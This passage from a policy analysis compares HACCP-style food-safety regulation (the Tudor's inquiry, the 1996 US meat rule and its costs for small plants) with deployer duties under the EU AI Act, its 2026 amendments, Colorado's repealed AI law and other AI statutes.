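The quickest way to expose such a plan is to watch employees work and ask them about it. At Tudor's, a few questions would have shown that most of the staff knew nothing about the plan. The inquiry recommended that officers talk to employees at every inspection and flag concerns on file for the next officer. This may be the easiest improvement to make, because an officer doesn't need training in microbiology to notice that an employee has never heard of the plan.

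Unannounced visits help because a firm can tidy up for an appointment. The abattoir scored 35 in July 1994 and 11 at an unannounced inspection the next month. Conditions may have worsened in between, but such a large fall suggests that the earlier score was too high. Even a short warning may give staff time to change what they are doing. After journalists secretly filmed workers at a 2 Sisters poultry plant picking chicken off the floor and apparently changing slaughter dates, a parliamentary committee examined the food industry's private inspection schemes. The schemes' "unannounced" visits came with 30 minutes' notice, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food safety checks found wanting, says 2 Sisters inquiry*. 2 Sisters is a large company, so a shortage of staff or expertise was probably not the main reason for what the journalists filmed.

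Product testing does not depend on the plan or on what the firm tells the inspector. The American service also found most of the worst plans this way. Of the 47 plants that received specialist reviews, 43 had failed laboratory tests for *Salmonella*, *Listeria* or *E. coli* O157.

Testing is slow, though. The service took one sample per production day, so a full set of 51 to 82 *Salmonella* samples took roughly 10 to 16 weeks at a plant working five days a week. Plants that failed two sets in a row passed a third an average of 20 months after the first failure. Rare contamination is also easy to miss. If one pack in 1,000 carries a pathogen, 60 random samples have only about a 6% chance of including a contaminated one. For a butcher like Tudor, testing the packing machine after cleaning would probably reveal more than testing the ham.

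### Rule-writing and expertise

Delegation saves the regulator some work, and Hutter and Amodu count the lower cost of drafting detailed rules among its advantages. But the regulator needs expertise to judge each firm's answer, as the dispute over Tudor's vacuum-packing machine shows.

Bridgend council told the inquiry that its decision to allow one machine for both raw and cooked meat was "reasonable" and that the rules were "unclear", according to BBC News' *E.coli meat inspections defended*. The Food Standards Agency's *FSA Local Authority Letter (EN/E/09/026), 22 May 2009* partly supports the council, since it confirmed that no specific provision banned this. Officers were to ask whether the firm's HACCP procedures covered the shared use, and to make sure the cleaning worked, for instance by microbiological testing. The council's excuse is weaker for 2005, when butchers still needed a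 licence under a scheme intended to keep raw and cooked meat apart.

If a rule required two machines, one for raw meat and one for cooked, experts would have to settle the question only once, and officers could check compliance by counting machines instead of assessing every butcher's cleaning routine, as they must without such a rule. The Food Standards Agency issued guidance on cross-contamination in 2011, and later officers seem to have found the decision easier. *Welsh butcher prosecuted for food hygiene offences* (Dodds, 2023) describes a routine inspection in August 2022 at a butcher's in Cwmbran, also in South Wales. Officers found one machine packing both raw and cooked meat and stopped the practice, and the firm's managing director later pleaded guilty when prosecuted.

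Fixed rules would have missed some of the problems at Tudor's, such as the bought-in meat left out of the plan. Somebody still had to compare the plan with the business, and people who can do that are scarce. An American official estimated that the inspection service might need 500 consumer safety officers, about one for every ten plants. In May 2002 it had 32. The district run from Alameda, California, had two officers for more than 500 plants and expected one round of reviews to take at least four years. If outside auditors do the checking, as they do for hiring algorithms in New York City, they need the expertise instead.

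Wales tried to improve its inspectors after the inquiry. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and Feed Law Enforcement in Wales* (2014) reports that the vast majority of officers had attended HACCP training and that all but one of the 22 councils had broadly carried out the recommendations. But the agency visited only ten councils. For most of the recommendations, it judged the other 12 from information they supplied, much as an inspector might judge a butcher from its written plan. All 22 councils had a system for flagging concerns to the next officer, but the agency found that two of the ten it visited were not using theirs effectively, which shows the risk of judging councils without visiting them.

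Money was also short. In 2012/13, Welsh councils spent £769,000, or 6%, less on food safety than the government's funding formula notionally allowed, although their reported figures were inconsistent. The agency could audit a council that neglected the work and publish the results, but Hutter and Amodu note that it could not compel improvement, and some of its audits found the same deficiencies year after year.

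## Safety gains, costs and closures under delegated duties

A hazard-analysis duty that makes food safer may be worth its cost, even if many plans are poor. The American meat and poultry industry is a good place to look for such an effect, because one rule covered plants of every size and economists studied what happened to them.

### The 1996 meat and poultry rule

In 1992 and 1993, an outbreak of *E. coli* O157 at Jack in the Box restaurants in the north-western United States killed four children. The US Department of Agriculture, whose oversight of HACCP plans GAO later criticised, issued a new rule in 1996. It had four main parts:

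- written cleaning routines, called sanitation standard operating procedures
- tests of carcasses for generic *E. coli*, a sign of contamination with faeces
- a HACCP plan covering the plant's products
- *Salmonella* tests on selected raw products, with a maximum level

Every plant had to start the cleaning routines and *E. coli* tests by January 1997. The deadline for the other two parts depended on plant size, according to *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002). Plants with 500 or more employees had until January 1998, smaller plants with at least 10 employees until January 1999, and those with fewer than 10 employees or annual sales below $2.5 million until January 2000.

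In the early 1980s, when this responsibility was still voluntary, the department offered plants more flexibility and lower inspection charges if they monitored their own control points. Only about 5% ever adopted the most comprehensive version, according to *Managing for Safer Food* (Ollinger and Mueller, 2003).

### Contamination and illness

The four parts were introduced close together, so it is hard to tell what the plan itself achieved. Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, tried to separate the effect of mandatory processes from that of managers' own decisions. They measured safety by the share of samples testing positive for *Salmonella*. Process regulation accounted for about a third of the reduction in positive samples, and managers' own actions for about two-thirds. They also report that regulation accounted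 for more than half of food-safety control at about a quarter of plants, and for all of it at some.

The case for a mandatory rule is strongest at those last plants, because their managers seem to have done little on their own. But the 1996 rule's process requirements included the cleaning routines as well as the HACCP plan, so the whole third can't be credited to the plan alone. The study also left out performance standards, so some of what looks like managers' initiative may have been a response to the *Salmonella* limit.

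The department's economists assumed that the rule would prevent 20% of the illnesses caused by meat and poultry; they did not observe a fall in illness either. By their most conservative method, this would save $1.9 billion a year. *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, a survey by the USDA Economic Research Service, found that plants spent about $570 million on one-off costs and another $380 million a year. If the one-off spending is spread over three years, the rule cost about $570 million a year and would have paid for itself by preventing about 6% of the illnesses. It may well have prevented that many, but the calculation can't show that it did.

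The survey is more useful for comparing the rule's parts, because managers named the part that did the most to control pathogens and the part that cost the most. The USDA Economic Research Service sent it to about 1,700 plants in 2001 and 2002, and 996 replied. It left out plants that handled meat as a sideline, so it missed many of the smallest businesses.

| Industry | HACCP plan most beneficial | HACCP plan most costly | Cleaning routines most beneficial | Cleaning routines most costly |
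|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 23% | 43% | 36% | 6% |
| Hog slaughter | 23% | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| Poultry slaughter | 29% | 26% | 24% | 5% |
| Cooked-meat processing | 37% | 58% | 45% | 14% |
| Raw-meat processing | 36% | 59% | 44% | 10% |

Except in poultry slaughter, more managers credited the cleaning routines than credited the plan, and far more complained about the plan's cost. In hog slaughter, managers at 53% of the smallest fifth of plants called the plan the most costly part, compared with 28% of the largest fifth. These are opinions, and a manager who hates paperwork may underrate its benefits. Most of the 43 managers who added written comments accepted that HACCP plans and tasks were necessary, but in about 60% of the comments, managers said the paperwork cost more than the tasks were worth.

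A critic of the rules also thinks that cleaning matters more. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, the Mercatus Center's testimony to a US Senate committee, argues that most safety failures in processing plants come from problems with cleaning, sanitation or management. It also argues that the American HACCP rules for seafood and juice failed. The main hazard in seafood was contaminated raw oysters, and sellers had no step at which they could remove the contamination. According to the testimony, illnesses from oysters had almost doubled by 2011.

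Better planning would not have given the oyster sellers control over the hazard. But we cannot tell from the increase how many people would have fallen ill without the rule, or whether the rule made cooked fish safer. The testimony argues that pasteurisation, not HACCP, solved the problem for juice, but it includes no illness figures. A juice maker might learn from a hazard analysis that it needs to pasteurise, but if nearly every juice maker should reach that conclusion, the government could simply require pasteurisation.

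### What a plan costs a small plant

Suppose a plan costs F to write and a plant produces q pounds of meat a year. If the plant recovers the cost in one year, the plan adds F/q to the cost of each pound. The survey put average planning costs at between $6,800 and $8,700 per plant, depending on the industry. Take $7,000 and two plants a hundredfold apart in output:

Small plant: $7,000 ÷ 200,000 pounds = 3.5 cents per pound

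Large plant: $7,000 ÷ 20,000,000 pounds = 0.035 cents per pound

Spreading the cost over five years would divide both figures by five, but the small plant would still pay a hundred times as much per pound. Real plants differ even more in size, with the smallest fifth of cattle slaughterers in the survey averaging 186,000 pounds a year and the largest fifth averaging 260 million. Similarly, a clinic that has to assess an AI product for one office would pay a hundred times as much per site as a hospital group that can use one assessment at a hundred sites, if the two assessments cost the same.

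Total spending on the rule was less lopsided. The survey's averages, in cents per pound, were:

| Industry | One-off costs, smallest fifth | One-off costs, largest fifth | Annual costs, smallest fifth | Annual costs, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 5.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Hog slaughter | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Poultry slaughter | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cooked-meat processing | 7.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
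| Raw-meat processing | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The smallest cattle plants paid about six times as much per pound as the largest in one-off costs and three times as much in annual costs. Large plants did more, which kept the gap far below a hundredfold. People in the industry told Muth and colleagues that large plants installed steam pasteurisers and hired as many as 20 extra quality-control staff. The smallest plants typically gave an existing employee, often the owner, about an hour of extra work a day.

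Planning made up only about 2% of the average cattle plant's one-off costs, but it was very expensive for some plants. One plant with 18 employees, which sold everything from fresh cuts to ready-to-eat products, wrote 19 HACCP plans. Nine employees met for an hour or two most weeks for 14 months, and one person worked half-time on the project for two and a half years. The manager put the labour cost, including the cleaning procedures, at well over $100,000. Four employees had attended separate training courses, and each came back with a different account of what the rule required.

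A plant that needs n plans pays roughly nF/q per pound. Small plants often make many products in small batches, so their n can be high as well as their q low. Consistent with this, Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation*, found that regulation favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. They also found that, except in chicken slaughter, mandated tasks cost 160% to 500% more than letting plants choose the technology they used to meet a standard. HACCP lets a firm choose its controls, but the firm must still do the prescribed analysis, monitoring and record-keeping, even if it could produce safe meat without them.

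*The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* (Hooker, Nayga and Siebert, 2002) covers smaller firms than most of those in the national survey. It draws on usable answers from 71 small and very small meat processors in Texas in 1999. The firms put the cost of HACCP at 4.8 cents per pound on average, while the government had forecast about 0.3 cents for setting up the system and running it for a year. Very small plants reported higher costs even after the researchers controlled for scale.

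Most of the Texas firms had not yet reached their deadline, so their figures were largely predictions, and owners who dreaded the rule may have guessed high. The government had overestimated at least the cost of training, which it expected to be about $5,000 for a very small plant, while the Texas firms reported about $2,000.

About 27% of the Texas firms expected to stop making some products. Muth and colleagues' interviewees said that many smaller plants dropped seasonal and ethnic foods to avoid writing separate plans for them. Dropping these foods might improve safety if they were dangerous, but a plant could also drop a safe sausage because it sold too few to justify the paperwork.

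### Size and existing capacity

Some evidence suggests that plant size did not matter much. Ollinger and Mueller found that sanitation and process control took up about the same share of costs at large and small plants. However, they projected the cost of HACCP from older sanitation tasks, so their estimate may miss the expense of writing plans. *Structural Change in the Meat and Poultry Industry and the Pathogen Reduction* used census data from 1987 to 2002 for five meat and poultry industries. It found that costs rose in some of them, but found little evidence that events over the period favoured large or small plants. Data covering 15 years can show how the industry eventually adjusted, but they may hide a burden that small plants bore for two or three years.

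The survey suggests that a plant's costs depended on its existing capacity as well as its size. Among the smaller half of cooked-meat processors, those that already had a process-control programme spent 2.0 cents per pound on one-off costs, while those without one spent 5.8 cents. Among the larger half, the figures were 2.2 and 2.4 cents, so existing capacity made little difference there. The better-prepared small plants may have differed in other ways, and there were only 24 of them, but the result is consistent with a duty costing most where a firm has to build its capacity from nothing.

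Mid-sized plants may also have been in a worse commercial position than the smallest ones. The survey's economists argued that a very small plant selling unusual products could pass the cost on to its customers, while the largest plants had hardly any extra cost per pound. A mid-sized plant selling ordinary beef had to match the largest plants' prices without their volume. An exemption based only on a very low headcount would not cover these mid-sized plants.

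Most plants had little commercial reason to plan well unless a customer or an inspector insisted, although Coglianese and Lazer's model allows that good planning can pay for itself. About 30% of the surveyed plants said their products kept longer after the rule, but only 2% reported a better yield of saleable meat, while 25% reported a worse one. More than half reported extra stoppages from at least one part of the rule and no offsetting reduction from another. The USDA Economic Research Service found that plants that exported or whose buyers set safety requirements used more sophisticated safety systems than other plants.

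### Which plants closed

Muth and colleagues counted the federally inspected plants that slaughtered cattle, hogs or other red-meat animals in 1993, 1996 and early 2000.

| Plant size | Left, 1993–1996 | Left, 1996–2000 | Entered, 1993–1996 | Entered, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0% |

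The large increase in exits among very small plants may partly reflect a longer second period. If that period lasted nearly four years, the annual exit rate rose only from about 4.2% to 5% for very small plants and fell from about 5.5% to 4.3% for small plants. New very small plants also opened at a higher rate, which Muth and colleagues attribute mostly to a strong economy. A plant counted as an exit had not always closed, since it might have stopped slaughtering but continued processing meat, or moved to state inspection.

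The researchers used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how size affected a plant's probability of leaving. The model covered 920 plants and controlled for their age, slaughter volume, ownership, local competition and wages, among other things. After these controls, very small plants were 35 percentage points more likely to leave than large ones, and small plants were 55 points more likely.

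These numbers are too imprecise to take literally. Only one of the 64 large plants left, so there were almost no large-plant exits to compare with those of smaller plants. The raw gaps were only about 18 and 15 points, and the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant. The model also covers only the years when the rule took effect, and small plants had already been leaving at higher rates than large ones before then.

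Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, addressed this last problem by comparing the years before, during and after the change. Small and very small meat slaughterers were more likely to close while the rule was taking effect than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule may therefore have hastened some closures that would have happened anyway, or it may have removed the plants least able to adapt.

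The pattern did not hold across the whole industry. Among small poultry slaughterers, the same study found little effect while the rule was being phased in, although there may have been one later. *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries* found that size made no difference to whether plants left the industry among the 4,300 that processed meat without slaughtering animals. If writing a plan had been enough to drive small firms out, we would expect small processors to have left at higher rates too, since they also had to write one.

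Muth and colleagues suggest that some managers closed their plants because they lacked the expertise to carry out the rule. This is plausible, but they did not measure expertise. Their model also had no measure of safety, so we cannot tell whether the plants that closed were more dangerous than those that stayed open. Using data from before the 1996 rule, Ollinger and Mueller found that large slaughter plants with poor sanitation and process control were more likely to go out of business, but that small ones could improve their chances of survival by neglecting the same tasks.

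### Formal systems in small firms

Evidence from workplace safety gives some support for requiring formal systems in small firms. Borley and Page's *A Reflection on the Current Local Authority Led Regulation Model* cites three works as evidence that accident rates improve where "discrete and focused regulations" oblige even small firms to have such systems. It gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A focused rule may also leave less for the owner to work out than an open-ended duty to find and control every hazard.

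Borley and Page also interviewed ten owners and managers of small and medium-sized businesses in Peterborough, England. The interviewees said they lacked the skills or capacity to regulate themselves and wanted frequent inspections and advice to continue. Borley and Page had chosen people who had dealt with safety regulators and wanted to share their views, so other owners may be less enthusiastic. Still, a formal system with regular visits is a different policy from a formal system alone, and small firms may need the visits as well as the system.

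For small meat plants, the evidence supports compulsory cleaning routines better than it supports a separate written hazard analysis for each product. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, written plans may add less in small plants because the owner often works on the production line and can see what a large plant's manager would need records to know. Small plants also switch products so often that a production run may end before it is steady enough to monitor usefully.

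This is a reasonable argument for letting small firms keep simpler and fewer records, but it assumes that the owner can recognise a hazard and knows which cleaning products work. At John Barr's shop in Wishaw, watching the staff clean would not have corrected the mistake about washing-up liquid, because the senior staff shared it.

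## What AI laws ask of deployers and integrators

The American meat rule required every plant, however small, to write its own hazard analysis. The EU AI Act instead puts most of the analysis on the firm that supplies an AI system (the "provider") and gives the deployer a list of narrower tasks.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An integrator that builds a CV-screening program on another company's model is usually the provider of the program, while the developer is the provider of the model. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, whose providers must run a risk-management process, check their training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. These duties are a full form of management-based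 regulation, and they can apply to a start-up with ten employees.

### What deployers must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the duties as they now stand. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
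- make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk even when used as instructed, stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make a decision
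- cooperate with the authorities.

In HACCP terms, the provider identifies the hazards and sets the limits, while the deployer monitors, corrects and keeps records. A small firm can handle those tasks more easily than it can write a full plan. But the deployer must also stop using the system when it has reason to think that following the instructions is dangerous, which requires someone in the firm to recognise a hazard the provider missed.

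Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harms occur. A small town council has the same duty as a national ministry, although in similar cases either can rely on an earlier assessment or one done by the provider.

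The deployer sends the results to the authority on a template that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has to develop. A template will help a council that doesn't know where to start. But staff could also complete every box without anyone at the council understanding the answers, as happened with the hygiene checklists that British caterers copied out.

### When a downstream firm becomes a provider

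Under Article 25, a deployer or other downstream firm takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider information, technical access and other help unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this obligation with a sentence in its terms, and a firm that ignores or overlooks that sentence takes on the provider's duties without the help.

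The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate test for firms that modify a general-purpose model. They treat such a firm as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others.

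Very few integrators will come near the one-third threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), an integrator would have to process about 5 trillion to reach one-third. Ten thousand CVs of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, so the integrator would have to process them all 500,000 times. Under the guideline, small integrators avoid the paperwork for models they have only adjusted. But a small adjustment can still change how a model behaves, and the amount of compute used doesn't measure that change. An integrator below the threshold remains fully responsible for any high-risk product it sells.

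### What changed in 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, no deployer yet has to comply with Article 26 or 27, but deployers must observe the Act's bans, some transparency rules and a general duty on staff training.

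The delay happened partly because public authorities and standards bodies lacked capacity. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the European standards organisations missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that providers could follow to comply. Many governments also failed to appoint their enforcement authorities on time, and some reported competing with private companies for scarce AI experts.

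Some deployers may have much longer to comply than the new dates suggest. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union's recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A firm that buys an old, unchanged product in 2029 could therefore have no Article 26 duties, while a competitor with a newer and perhaps safer product has all of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. For products built on general-purpose models, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

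The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. Since February 2025, it had required them to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Recital 8 explains that the stricter duty did not suit every firm and created an extra burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises".

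The evidence for that burden is thin. In 2025 the European Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to comply with parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses, nearly half from firms with more than 750 employees. About 54% of those who answered the question said the literacy duty had raised their costs because they were unsure what it required, even though they were already training staff. The Commission estimated the average extra cost at up to €1,000 per company. It wanted to remove the duty from companies and have governments encourage training instead, but the final law kept a weaker duty on companies and added public support for training.

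If uncertainty was the main burden, examples of adequate training might have helped more than a weaker duty. In a separate consultation of small and medium-sized firms, uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules applied was also the most common difficulty, reported by 30%, while 12% mentioned a lack of resources. Many British caterers had likewise been unsure what hazard analysis required of them. The new Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples, but its vaguer wording may leave a small deployer even less sure how much training is enough.

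The regulation also extended relief for small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees. Small mid-caps may use a simplified form for technical documentation, can scale their quality-management system to their size, and face lower maximum fines. All small and medium-sized firms can now use simplified quality management, which was previously available only to firms with fewer than ten employees.

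Except for the lower fines, this relief mainly benefits providers. The European Commission expected the simpler documentation to save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system and to benefit 1,250 companies. But by its own assumptions, only about 520 companies would benefit. It assumed that 41% of the EU's 38,000 small mid-caps use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of the developers are affected.

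Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much for high-risk systems and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic and bought time. That view of the changes is largely true for deployers, because the wording of Article 26 stayed the same. Some deployers will get an easier form for the rights assessment, which can now include material from a data-protection assessment, but their other tasks will be the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026.

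### Where the cost estimates come from

The best-known estimates of the Act's cost per system come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, published with the original proposal. The Commission used a standard method, multiplying the hours each task should take by an average wage.

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Supplier |
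| Provision of information | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Supplier not already following good practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | User |

The first three lines add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to about €10,000. It expected the real extra cost to be €6,000 to €7,000, because suppliers would do some of the work anyway. All five lines add up to €29,277, about 17% of the €170,000 the Commission assumed an average system costs to develop. That total combines the costs of two firms, so it is a poor guide to what either would pay.

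The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, appears to have applied the 17% to all European spending on AI, and arrived at a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the research institute that led the underlying cost study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that most AI systems are not high-risk and that the 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements.

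The relevant cost for a deployer is human oversight, which the European Commission estimated at €5,000 to €8,000 a year per high-risk system, or about a tenth of one full-time job. The Commission treated record-keeping as nearly free because the system would create its own logs. The same document gives the average value added by a firm with fewer than ten employees as €69,000 a year, so overseeing one system would take 7% to 12% of that.

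The true cost could be lower for a firm that already checks its decisions carefully. It could also be much higher, because the estimate predates the rights assessment and has no separate line for training staff, investigating a suspected fault or explaining decisions to the people affected. Four years after the estimate, the European Commission acknowledged that it still had no reliable figures for compliance costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply.

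### A 30-person recruitment agency

Suppose an agency with 30 employees buys a program that reads CVs and ranks the candidates for each job. The Act lists this kind of recruitment software as high-risk. Assume the high-risk rules have taken effect and the program is new enough to fall under them.

| EU duty | What the agency needs to meet it |
|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Training on how the ranking works and where it can go wrong |
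| Follow the instructions (Article 26(1)) | Clear instructions from the provider, and somebody to turn them into office procedures |
| Human oversight (26(2)) | A trained recruiter with time to check rankings and authority to overrule them |
| Suitable input data (26(4)) | Accurate job descriptions and CVs in a format the program reads properly |
| Monitor, suspend and report (26(5)) | A way to notice faults, a contact at the provider, and another way to screen CVs |
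| Keep logs (26(6)) | Storage for six months, or a contract giving access to the provider's copy |
| Inform workers (26(7)) | A notice, if it uses the program on people it already employs, such as temporary staff |
| Data-protection assessment, where required (26(9)) | Information from the provider, and somebody who knows data-protection law |
| Inform candidates (26(11)) | A notice in the application process |
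| Cooperate with authorities (26(12)) | Organised records and a named contact |
| Explain decisions on request (Article 86) | An account of the program's role that a rejected candidate can understand |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Normally nothing, unless the agency provides a public service, such as a state job-placement scheme |

Several of these require little more than an organised office. An administrator can put a notice on the application form and save the logs.

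Oversight is harder because it takes time. If the agency receives 500 CVs a week and assigns a tenth of a job to oversight, as the Commission estimates, the recruiter has about four hours a week, or 29 seconds per CV. The recruiter could check only a sample, perhaps concentrating on candidates the program ranked low. But the agency probably bought the program to avoid reading CVs, so the recruiter will face constant pressure to accept its ranking. A recruiter blamed for slow placements may also have the training for oversight but not, in practice, the authority.

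Monitoring for discrimination is harder still, even for an agency with a good statistician. Suppose that in one month the program shortlists 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. The gap is 5 percentage points, but its standard error is about 5.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, the agency would need about 460 men and 460 women before the gap reached twice the standard error. Differences between jobs would complicate the comparison. A provider with a hundred client agencies could collect enough results in days, if its contracts allowed it to.

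The agency can check for ethnic bias only if it knows the candidates' ethnicity, which European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The agency would also need to restrict access, document its reasons and delete the data afterwards. Article 4a does not require anyone to run the check, and a small agency will probably decide against it.

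Suppose a recruiter stopped using the program and asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. On a plain reading of Article 25, the agency would have changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a quality-management system. CEPS estimated that building a quality-management system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The agency could now use the simplified version, but even a fraction of that cost would be out of proportion to a recruiter's shortcut. If the chatbot's terms clearly ruled out high-risk uses, its maker would not have to hand over any documentation. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when ordinary use of a chatbot makes a deployer a provider.

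The agency could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaching its Article 26 duties. The lower cap applies to a firm of its size, so with a turnover of €4 million, the maximum would be €120,000. The risk of a fine is a strong reason to produce records, but it doesn't give the agency more candidates to compare or more time to read CVs.

### Colorado's law and its repeal

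The requirements for deployers in Colorado's 2024 AI Act were closer to HACCP. A business using a high-risk system for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, maintain a risk-management programme, and complete an impact assessment every year and after a substantial modification.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers access to the developer's impact assessment. The 30-person agency would have qualified with an off-the-shelf system. It would have lost the exemption if it had trained the system on its own past hires, which makes sense because a system can learn prejudices from past hiring decisions.

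Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* describes sustained industry opposition, including complaints that the law would burden smaller companies disproportionately. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, the federal government moved to join the case, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

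The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a person. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami, the deployer must give notice beforehand, which can be done by posting it prominently in public. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the system. Deployers must keep records for three years, including which version of the system they used.

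Human review is less new than Levi and Ghaemmaghami suggest, since the 2024 law already provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The larger change is that no deployer now has to run a risk-management programme or carry out impact assessments. SB 26-189 has no small-business exemption, but the agency, with 30 employees, would have been exempt from those two duties under the 2024 law. The repeal therefore relieved a company with 500 employees far more than it relieved the agency.

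Notices and explanations require less expertise than a risk assessment, and they are easier to check because a rejected candidate knows whether a letter arrived. But each one covers a single case, so a candidate can point out that the program misread a qualification but cannot see that it ranks women lower across a thousand applications. The 2024 law would have required large deployers to look for such a pattern, while the new law leaves that to whoever chooses to investigate.

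Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, SB 26-189, and penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, firms get 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected and was not knowing or repeated, which helps a small deployer that made an honest mistake. The law also divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility, and it voids some indemnities, contract terms that make one firm pay for the other's fault.

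### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers firms that develop AI and firms that use it to offer products or services. For high-impact uses, including hiring, these firms must have a risk-management plan, explain results as far as technically possible and provide human supervision. The Act generally treats a business that only uses a finished AI product as a user, which does not have equivalent duties. On that reading, the integrator that sells the CV program would have these duties, but not the recruitment agency.

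China has no single law comparable to the EU's. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to firms that offer such services to the public, including those that build on another company's model. A restaurant chain that puts a chatbot on its website could therefore count as a provider, but the rules would not cover a chain that uses the same model only internally. The recruitment agency would have duties under the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires any organisation that uses personal data for automated decisions to assess the impact first and keep a record. That law has no general exemption for small firms.

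### Laws for the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws that focus on the companies that train frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same date and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

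These are still management-based rules, since each developer writes its own framework. But they apply to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and specialist safety staff, much like the large firms that Braithwaite had in mind when he expressed confidence in company rule-writing. The state also has far fewer firms to supervise than it would under a law covering every employer that uses AI.

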